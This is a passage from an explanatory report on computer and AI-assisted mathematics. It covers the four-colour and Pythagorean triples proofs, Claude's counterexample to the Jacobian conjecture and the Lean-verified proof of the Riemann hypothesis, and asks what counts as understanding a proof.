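Later proofs use more configurations because they were designed to meet further requirements. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) needed 2,822 to use only the simplest kind of reducibility. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) used 8,202 to guarantee that the number of places where a network can be simplified grows in proportion to the network's size. Earlier proofs guaranteed one such place.

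They found their set by guided search. A program reported each kind of neighbourhood that their list did not yet cover, and they looked for a new configuration to cover it. They repeated this until the list covered every kind. More than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods were possible, so the program had to treat large groups of them together. The search took months of computing, but checking the finished proof takes a couple of hours on a powerful machine.

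### Colouring the whole numbers

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) solved a problem that needed much less theory and much more computing than the four-colour theorem did. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. The paper showed that such a colouring is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825, so the answer is no.

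If the colouring fails for the numbers up to some point, it fails for all of them, so one finite case is enough. But nobody knew beforehand that such a point existed, so the search might never have ended.

A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that none exists for 7,825, it has to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits, which is far too many to try one by one. Heule and Kullmann (2017) explain the alternative in *The Science of Brute Force* with a smaller puzzle, which is to colour the numbers from 1 to 9 so that no three different numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* all have the same colour. If 1 and 3 are both blue, for example, 4 can't be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4.

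1. Since 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, both 2 and 4 must be red.
2. Since 2 + 4 = 6, 6 must be blue.
3. Since 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9, both 7 and 9 must be red.
4. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red.

Two choices have ruled out 128 colourings at once. With a good order of choices, six cases cover all 512.

For the Pythagorean problem, the program first removed triples that could not affect the answer. If a number belongs to only one triple, the program can colour it after the other two, so that triple can be ignored. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. To choose which number to split on, the program tried each colour for a candidate and measured how much this restricted the rest. It divided the problem into a million parts and then divided each part again.

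With the default rule for choosing, the computation would have taken an estimated 300,000 hours of processor time. Heule and colleagues tuned the rule's constants by hand for this problem, reducing the total to about 35,000 hours, or two days on 800 processors. More than half of that time went into deciding how to split the problem rather than solving the parts. This was guided search in the sense used so far, although Heule and colleagues defend it as brute force.

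The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) confirmed the result with a formally verified checker in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*.

### Must there be a reason?

The usual objection to such proofs is that they show that a statement is true but not why. Thomas wrote in 1998 that the four-colour theorem was "not yet fully understood". In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone will ever understand the answer that AI recently found to another old problem.

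The first section's test for mathematical understanding was whether someone can say which assumption is crucial and what would go wrong without it. The four-colour proof partly passes. It uses the assumption that the map is flat (or on a sphere) twice, to show that the charges add up to a positive number and that Kempe's chains cannot cross. On a doughnut-shaped surface, the charges add up to zero, the chains can get past each other, and some maps need seven colours. But the proof gives no general reason why each configuration on the list is reducible. Robertson and colleagues chose most of their 32 rules by trial and error and saw no pattern in them. If one configuration had failed the reducibility check, they could have adjusted the rules and looked for others.

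The Pythagorean proof explains less, though the computation did show why colouring fails at 7,825. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, which therefore can't be red or blue. The reason those four numbers must be coloured this way is hard to extract from the 200 terabytes of proof.

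Heule and Kullmann reply that there may be no better explanation to find. They call a short, provable statement "alien" if its only proofs are far too long for people to follow. Such statements must exist. If every provable statement had a proof below some length that we could calculate from the statement, a computer could decide whether any given statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every statement in ordinary mathematics.

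The reply is therefore serious, but it doesn't settle any particular case. Heule and Kullmann do not claim to know that the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem has no short proof, and they class the four-colour theorem as "weakly human" because people devised its cases and could in principle follow them. They also describe a case, the Erdős discrepancy problem, in which a conceptual proof came later. The task is to show that any endless list of +1s and −1s has evenly spaced terms whose sum is as far from zero as we like. A program first proved that a sum beyond 2 must appear within 1,161 terms. Terence Tao then proved the general statement without a computer search. The exact figure of 1,161 still rests on the computation and may always do so.

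The fact that a problem has stayed open for decades is weak evidence that it has no short proof. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for over fifty years. The mathematician Noga Alon said that "surprisingly, the proof is short" (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*).

Length is also an imperfect measure of how well a proof explains its result. People can understand a proof of several hundred pages if they can grasp its plan, and a short calculation may explain nothing. Heule and Kullmann's practical argument is stronger. The same methods can verify that a computer chip or a railway signalling system has no dangerous fault, which matters more to passengers than an elegant explanation of why.

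### Graph colouring after 1976

The computer proof of 1976 seems to have helped the theory of graph colouring rather than discouraged it. Discharging became a standard tool, and mathematicians could build on the theorem without knowing why it was true. Thomas, with Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, used the theorem to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which extends it to networks that can't be drawn without crossings. They showed that a smallest counterexample to the five-colour case could be drawn without crossings if one dot were removed. Four colours are then enough for the rest, and the dot can have the fifth.

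Even checking the proof produced some theory. Because Coq required every step to be exact, Gonthier developed a new way to treat flat networks without geometry, which he describes in *The Four Colour Theorem* (2008). The 2026 proof showed that reducible configurations also occur in "flat" areas, where every dot has six neighbours. Mathematicians had not searched these areas in earlier proofs. Such areas also exist on other surfaces, and Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who found the proof are now applying their methods to those surfaces. The number of steps needed to colour a network of *n* dots also fell from about *n*² to *n* log *n*, and *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026) reduced it to a multiple of *n*, the best possible.

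Dissatisfaction probably contributed to this progress, since Robertson and colleagues began their proof because they could not convince themselves that the old one was right. Fifty years later, every correct proof still follows Heesch's outline, which is a better argument that the computer proof held theory back. Yet mathematicians have tried other routes. Thomas describes how Louis Kauffman turned the theorem into an equivalent statement about multiplying vectors, which nobody could prove independently. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) counts four attempts in ten years that used ideas from physics, and says that the earlier ones only produced equivalent statements that might be just as hard to prove. Its own method shows that one small configuration is reducible.

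In October 2026 Inoue and colleagues wrote that all correct proofs still used computers. Carsten Thomassen, a co-author, told Quanta that he would never stop thinking about a proof without one. The best recent result that people can check by hand suggests that such a proof may be far off. *5-Coloring Planar Graphs with a Color Class of Order at Most |V|/6* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and Miyashita, 2025) proves that five colours are enough even if one of them covers at most a sixth of the dots. The rarest colour in any five-colouring already covers at most a fifth, and a proof of the four-colour theorem would have to reduce that share to zero.

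## The Jacobian conjecture: a counterexample explained after it was found

The proof of the four-colour theorem had to cover every map, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on social media a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic had released in June. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post, which gave a formula that anyone could check but did not explain why it worked. Other mathematicians supplied most of an explanation within days.

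### What the conjecture claimed

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns as many new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) is reversible, because subtracting *x*² from the second number recovers *y*.

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map magnifies a small area or volume around each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is locally reversible, so points close enough together land in different places. The example's determinant is 1 everywhere. The map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y*²) has determinant 2*y*, which is zero when *y* = 0. It folds the plane along that line, so (*x*, *y*) and (*x*, −*y*) land in the same place.

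The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map that is locally reversible everywhere must also be reversible as a whole. The question is about complex numbers, where a polynomial map is locally reversible everywhere if its Jacobian determinant is never zero. Every nonconstant polynomial equals zero somewhere in the complex numbers, so this determinant must be constant. Mathematicians therefore usually state the conjecture for maps whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

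With one variable the conjecture is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. It fails for functions that are not polynomials. For example, the slope of *eˣ* is never zero, but *eˣ* equals 1 at both 0 and 2π*i*. According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), mathematicians had proved the conjecture before 2026 for polynomials of degree 2 in any number of variables, and for two variables up to degree 100. Sergey Pinchuk had also found a map of the real plane that is locally reversible everywhere but not reversible as a whole, though its determinant is not constant. The two-variable conjecture is still open.

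### Three points that land together

Alpöge's map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

1. (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
2. *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
3. 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, no two points would map to the same place. But three points map to (−1/4, 0, 0).

The first is (0, 0, −1/4), where almost every term vanishes. The second is (1, −3/2, 13/2). There *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, and the three results are

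- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point is (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Changing the signs of *x* and *y* leaves the first result unchanged and reverses the signs of the other two, which are zero anyway.

The determinant takes longer to work out by hand, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that someone had checked the result in Lean by the time the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it in Isabelle, another proof checker. They also proved that adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every dimension above three.

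Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Buzzard said that understanding something means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. This is close to this report's test for understanding in mathematics, which the formula alone does not meet.

### Could blind search have found it?

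Two days after the announcement, Tao (2026) argued in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post on his blog What's new, that brute force would have been very unlikely to find this map. The map has degree 7. Its Jacobian determinant is a sum of products of three derivatives, each of degree up to 6, so it could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has (21 × 20 × 19)/6 = 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's figure of 1,299 is a slip.) Tao compared this number with the 120 coefficients of one polynomial of degree 7. The map has three such polynomials, so a fairer comparison is with 360 coefficients, which still leaves almost four equations for each coefficient.

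Choosing the 360 coefficients at random would almost certainly fail. Even if each were a whole number from −4 to 4, there would be about 10³⁴³ maps to try.

But the same count applies to the map that sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*⁷, *z*), which also has degree 7 and has determinant 1 everywhere. We can replace *x*⁷ with any polynomial in *x*, and add any polynomial in *x* and *y* to *z*, without changing the determinant. So a system that seems to have far too many equations has infinitely many solutions. The count relies on the equations being unrelated, which they are not for maps with a pattern.

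If we multiply *x* by some nonzero number *k*, divide *y* by *k* and divide *z* by *k*², the first result of Alpöge's map is divided by *k*², the second is divided by *k* and the third is multiplied by *k*. (With *k* = −1, this turns the second of the three points into the third.) This pattern rules out most terms in the three polynomials. For example, *x*⁵ can't appear in any of them. The pattern also limits the determinant to products of *xy* and *x*²*z*, which removes most of the equations. The table shows how much each restriction shrinks the problem.

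| Maps allowed | Coefficients to find | Equations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Three polynomials of degree 7 | 360 | 1,329 |
| Degrees 7, 6 and 4, as in Alpöge's map | 239 | 679 |
| The same, with the scaling pattern | 20 | 23 |
| The same, with no powers of *z* above the first | 16 | 18 |

The last row still has slightly more equations than coefficients, so the count gives no reason to expect a solution. But finding out whether one exists does not require luck on the scale of 10³⁴³. Trying every whole number from −12 to 12 for each of the 16 coefficients would take about 740,000 years at a billion maps a second, but solving the equations is much faster and can be done by hand.

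Tao's argument, which was only about brute force, is therefore right, but it doesn't rule out a guided search limited to maps with a scaling pattern. *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) studies such maps, for which a finite number of much smaller searches replaces the one enormous search. If the results must scale in the same three ways as *x*, *y* and *z*, and the powers of *k* run from −3 to 3, there are at most 343 patterns for each choice of degrees. A determined mathematician with a computer could probably have worked through many of them years ago.

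### Tao's explanation

Tao calls this kind of work "digestion", which means reworking a correct result until people understand why it is true. He wanted an explanation with as few unexplained "miracles" as possible. The explanation starts with polynomial multiplication, which has no obvious connection to the formula.

Take a linear polynomial *L* = *at* + *b* and a quadratic *Q* = *ct*² + *dt* + *e*. Their product is the cubic

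*act*³ + (*ad* + *bc*)*t*² + (*ae* + *bd*)*t* + *be*

Multiplication is therefore a polynomial map that takes the five numbers *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e* to the four coefficients of the cubic. It is not reversible, because a cubic with three different roots can be split into a linear polynomial and a quadratic in three ways. In (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), for example, any of the three factors can be the linear polynomial, and the other two multiply to give the quadratic.

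Locally, though, we can tell which factor was the linear one. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, so the root of *L* stays close to where it was. This fails only if *L* and *Q* share a root. There is also a trivial ambiguity, since doubling *L* and halving *Q* leaves the product unchanged. One equation takes care of both problems:

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1

The left side is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root, so setting it to 1 ensures that they don't. It also doubles when we double *L* and halve *Q*, so the equation allows only one scaling of each pair. Multiplication is now locally reversible everywhere, but most cubics still come from three different pairs. This is the behaviour Keller asked about.

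The remaining step is to reduce the five inputs and four outputs to three of each. Tao fixed the coefficient of *t*² in the cubic at 1, which leaves three coefficients as the outputs. The five inputs must satisfy two equations, so they form a three-dimensional set. But the conjecture is about maps that accept *any* three numbers, so this set must be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. That requires three coordinates that can take any values, with the five inputs given by polynomials in the coordinates and the coordinates given by polynomials in the five inputs. Most sets defined by equations like these have no such coordinates.

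This one does. If *a* is not zero, we can choose *b* and *c* freely, and the two equations determine *d* and *e*. If *a* is zero, the equations reduce to *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* = *c* = 1, while *d* and *e* are free. For each value of *a*, the solutions therefore form a flat plane. Tao showed that these planes fit together smoothly and found the coordinates. In Alpöge's notation, *x* is *a*, and 1 + *xy*, which keeps appearing in the formula, is *b*. The three outputs are the constant term of the cubic, twice the coefficient of *t* and twice the coefficient of *t*³.

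The target (−1/4, 0, 0) then stands for the cubic 0*t*³ + *t*² + 0*t* − 1/4, or *t*² − 1/4. The three points that map to this target correspond to the three ways of splitting the polynomial.

| Point | *L* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | *t*² − 1/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | *t* − 1/2 | *t* + 1/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −*t* − 1/2 | −*t* + 1/2 |

With this explanation, a reader can see without calculating why three points should map to the same point and why points close to each other should not. It also shows why it is crucial to assume that *L* and *Q* share no root. If they could share one, the map would no longer be locally reversible there.

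We know why such a map would be a counterexample, but not quite why it exists. Tao could have fixed a different coefficient of the cubic, or a combination of coefficients. He sorted these choices into three types, and only one type gives ordinary space. He could verify this with algebra, but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle".

Gao describes a more geometric account that David Speyer gave on 23 July. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and for a suitable cubic curve there are usually three. Choosing a point on the curve and moving a given distance along the tangent there defines a map. This map is three-to-one and folds only along the curve. A third variable and a change of coordinates then move the fold to infinity. Two points with the same image go off to infinity where they would normally merge, so the new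 map has no fold at any finite point.

These explanations helped mathematicians find more examples. Within a day of the announcement, Gallagher had found a counterexample for every number of colliding points from three upwards. Gao extended Speyer's picture to more variables and found maps that do not reduce to the three-variable ones. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) revisits other conjectures that are equivalent to Keller's.

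Krenn and his colleagues had studied their detector designs for half a year without finding an explanation. The Jacobian map was easier to understand, perhaps because it fits on three lines and the ideas behind it were old. Gao calls the tangent construction "strikingly classical". AI also helped explain the map. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations, and Claude Fable 5 helped Gao with the proofs and the writing.

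### How the model found the map

The announcement did not include the prompts or describe the method. According to Ramos and colleagues, it credited Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment. In September, van den Essen wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example.

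This leaves open who chose the terms of the search. The model may have looked only at maps with a scaling pattern, started from an idea like Tao's, or done something else. Alpöge, who has spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind, may also have contributed a good deal. In a mailing-list discussion that van Tol (2026) started with *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)*, one person linked to Claude's answer to a question about how someone could come up with the map. Such an answer is a reconstruction, not a record of how the map was found. Another person mentioned a video suggesting that a Russian paper from 1999 contains a similar map in two variables, which is not polynomial because it involves division. A summary of a video is weak evidence, but if the model knew that paper, it had less to invent.

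Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, tried to find the map by hand. He made use of the fact that no component of a reversible map can be a product of two simpler polynomials. Reversing the map would turn that component into a single variable such as *x*, and *x* is not a product of simpler polynomials. So any map with a constant non-zero determinant and a component that factors is a counterexample. The third component of Alpöge's map is *x*(2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*). Van den Essen proceeded as follows:

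1. Take *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, which factors, as the third component. It extends *x* + *x*²*y*, the simplest two-variable polynomial that factors and could be part of such a map as far as its slopes are concerned.
2. Let the other two components contain *z* only to the first power. The determinant then has a part with *z*², a part with *z* and a part without *z*.
3. Choose polynomials that make the *z*² part vanish, then the *z* part, taking the simplest option each time.
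4. Make the remaining part constant. This comes down to 9*λ*² + 12*λ* + 4 = 0 for the last unknown number, and the only solution is *λ* = −2/3.

The result is Alpöge's map, apart from some rescaling. Van den Essen could deal with one part of the determinant at a time, so the search resembles the lock with clicking dials. The search needs only mathematics that was available to Keller.

But he had advantages that nobody had before July. He knew that a counterexample existed, and he knew from Alpöge's map what sort of third component to try. The "simplest option" is also easier to recognise once the answer is known. Even so, he at first assumed that extending *x* + *x*²*y* to a three-variable counterexample was too much to hope for. At the end he noticed that his own map does this after a small change of variables. His expectations seem to have hindered him more than the algebra did, much as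 school arithmetic hindered the students who would not turn a plus sign into an equals sign.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain less of the map. They show that the scaling pattern and two further conditions allow exactly the map's 16 terms. The first condition is that *z* appears only to the first power. The second is that each polynomial has a term of highest degree containing *x*³ and *z*. Nobody would have had reason to require the second condition without seeing the answer. They leave the coefficients as an open problem. Antonov, in *Jacobian conjecture counterexample by LLM*, also ran a brute-force search, but guided it with results from Wolfram Language, a computer algebra system.

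The choice of representation may have made the counterexample harder to find. Mathematicians had shown that the conjecture would hold for all maps if it held for a simple kind, in which each output is one of the variables plus the cube of a linear expression. This made these maps attractive to anyone hoping for a proof. But *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* gives a counterexample of this kind that has 90 variables. There may be smaller ones, but someone who searched only these maps with a handful of variables could easily have missed a counterexample that needs just three variables in its original form.

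### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

The Jacobian result fitted a common view of what AI can do in mathematics. *Brute intelligence*, an essay written the same week, quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who said the result had not changed his view of AI. He said that if a short counterexample exists and people have missed it because the search is "a pain", "AI will find it". The essay calls this a new kind of brute force, comparable to a million scientists in a million labs working on the same thing. Its other example is Dmitry Rybin, who disproved a different conjecture with ChatGPT that week. His first message included "You should do a breakthrough", and his three later messages mostly told the model to keep going.

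There is good reason to expect AI to do well at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that a computer can often check quickly, so a model can propose many candidates and find out which ones fail. A general proof has to cover infinitely many cases, and any step can contain a mistake that is hard to spot. In July, Buzzard said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tended to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text.

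Results from the following months don't support the view that AI is *mainly* good at counterexamples. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, including a 199-page proof in number theory that has since passed a check in Lean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent. Most of the rest were general proofs. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues point out is too little for a swarm of thousands of agents. Alpöge's next famous result, on the Riemann hypothesis, was also a proof.

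A figure of 21 percent means little unless we know how many of the problems had counterexamples to find. Suppose 10 of 100 open conjectures are false, and an AI settles 5 of those and 20 of the 90 true ones. Only a fifth of its results are counterexamples, but its success rate is more than twice as high for the false conjectures as for the true ones.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found no support for the view that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. By its account, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. A better test than counting AI's results alone is to compare them with those of human mathematicians. If AI had a special advantage with counterexamples, they should make up a larger share of its results than of people's.

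Even that comparison would be imperfect, because people may already have found the easier counterexamples, which would leave fewer for AI, and because a famous conjecture that many mathematicians have tried to refute is more likely to be true. But the October proofs show that AI can do much more than find counterexamples. Blumberg's claim is compatible with this, since he said only that AI will find short counterexamples where they exist.

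## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof and the search for its explanation

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In July he had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the Riemann hypothesis is true, so no counterexample could have settled it. By the day after the proof's release, computers had checked every step, but nobody could yet explain in ordinary mathematical language why the theorem holds.

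### What Riemann proposed

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but their exact positions look random. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that their distribution never strays far from the expected pattern, as Yates (2026) puts it in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. For example, a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral predicts 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion, which is 38,263 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error at that point can't be more than about 1.1 million, and the largest possible error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

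The precise statement concerns the zeta function. When *s* is greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Each zero of the extended function adds a wave to the distribution of the primes, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. Riemann proposed that all the zeros except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on have real part 1/2. If so, the nontrivial zeros lie on a single vertical line, and no wave grows faster than the square root of the number up to which the primes are counted.

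In the 1940s André Weil proved a similar statement for number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. For eighty years nobody could adapt such a proof to the whole numbers, which is one reason to expect that something was missing. Tao told Patel in March 2026 that "we're pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or else that someone has to find a new connection between two areas of mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes this remark and reports that Tao later guessed 2050 for a proof with the help of AI. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus also expected a much later date, about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

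### A documented search in August

Claude had already made one serious attempt on the hypothesis. Anthropic published an account of it, with detailed transcripts, in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude produced and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of itself working on parts of the task. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, tested claims against known zeros and refereed one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens (word fragments), very roughly as much text as 200 novels.

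The attempt failed, but it led Claude to improve a related result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the nontrivial zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 percent. There are infinitely many zeros, so these figures are long-run shares. Even a share of 100 percent would not prove the hypothesis, because some zeros could still lie off the line. In the same sense, 100 percent of whole numbers are not perfect squares, although there are infinitely many squares.

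Claude's proof combined existing work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced methods for studying the zeros that assumed the hypothesis was true. Several mathematicians had recently removed that assumption, and Claude used their results along with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof set up an algebraic expression in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off it negative ones, then used two totals to limit the number of each. In a simpler case, if ten numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 10, at least 8²/10 = 6.4 of the numbers must be positive, which means at least seven. Anthropic considers the decisive step to be treating the positive and negative parts together.

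This was guided search by the first section's definitions, and a rare case in which the failed attempts are on record. Sumner chose the problem but hardly any of the terms of the search, since his messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude settled on the proportion of zeros as something it could make progress on. The result builds on decades of human papers. Afterwards, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the proof and wrote a shorter version. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the proof.

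The shorter version soon led to more work by people outside the company. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35 percent by Knausgård from October. Experts could read the argument and change parts of it, as is normal for a mathematical result. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself, and the November proof took a different approach.

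### Seventeen million lines of Lean

People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge announced his in a four-page note, but the proof itself was in the accompanying Lean code, in which *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument, and that it would be wrong to post a huge document that nobody could read.

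On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had asked four questions:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it got there. Alpöge and Claude therefore had no chance to word it to suit their proof.
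2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement, rather than one that merely looks like it? Two independent programs compared them and found them identical.
4. Is every step valid? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

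The easiest way to cheat in Lean is to add the desired result, or something close to it, as an axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported on the day of the release that the code used only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the checks again at the University of Waterloo. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for instance, how many primes end in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

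Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, soon shortened the proof. On 25 November they posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks of the short version finished the next day, and six checkers accepted it. Even when a first proof is extremely long, its length is evidently poor evidence that no shorter one exists.

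*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written proof as 60,000 pages, far more than anyone could read. Many readers heard a figure of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge had put in a footnote to the announcement as a joke. He admitted a few days later that he had aimed for length because he found big numbers funny. Nobody had tried to shorten the version behind either figure.

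### How the argument goes

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps of a well-understood kind. The estimate concerns a weighted sum over the primes and their powers. Take every prime power *n* up to some number *y*. Give it the weight log *p*, where *p* is the prime in question, multiply this by *y*/*n* − 1, and add up the results. For *y* = 10 the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is 9.114. There is also a smooth formula that predicts the sum,

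*y* log *y* − (1 + γ)*y* + log 2π

where γ is about 0.577. For *y* = 10 it gives 9.092, so the sum is 0.023 above the prediction. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap can never be much more than 0.046 times the square root of *y*, which is about 0.15 here.

The proof runs in the other direction, from the primes to the zeros:

1. Show that certain combinations of such sums never rise much more than √*y* above their predicted values, for every *y* in some very long ranges.
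2. Suppose that some zero lies to the right of the line. Its wave would eventually push the sum above this ceiling, so there is no such zero. A ceiling is enough, without a floor, because the wave swings both ways.
3. The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left either.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step. Alpöge wanted to imitate a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a problem like Weil's, which was to bound the number of solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats. So if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

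Mathematicians test whether a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, which had been an obstacle to using the method for the original hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift in the chain takes the place of one more repetition. For primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a million when *X* is a trillion. According to the part of the announcement that Mowshowitz reprints, Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

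The same announcement is the main evidence for who did what. Alpöge says he was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he steered the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline begins on 6 October, with an OpenAI result that used a Stepanov-style determinant, and ends on 16 November.

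The division of labour was very different from the one in August. Alpöge is a number theorist who had hoped since his student days to work on this problem, and he chose the analogy that defined the search. But Claude contributed at least one of the central ideas and most of the technical work, some of it in areas that Alpöge did not know well. There is less evidence than for August, because it comes from a participant's short recollection, with dates that Claude compiled for him, and it does not show how many approaches failed.

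### What mathematicians have worked out since

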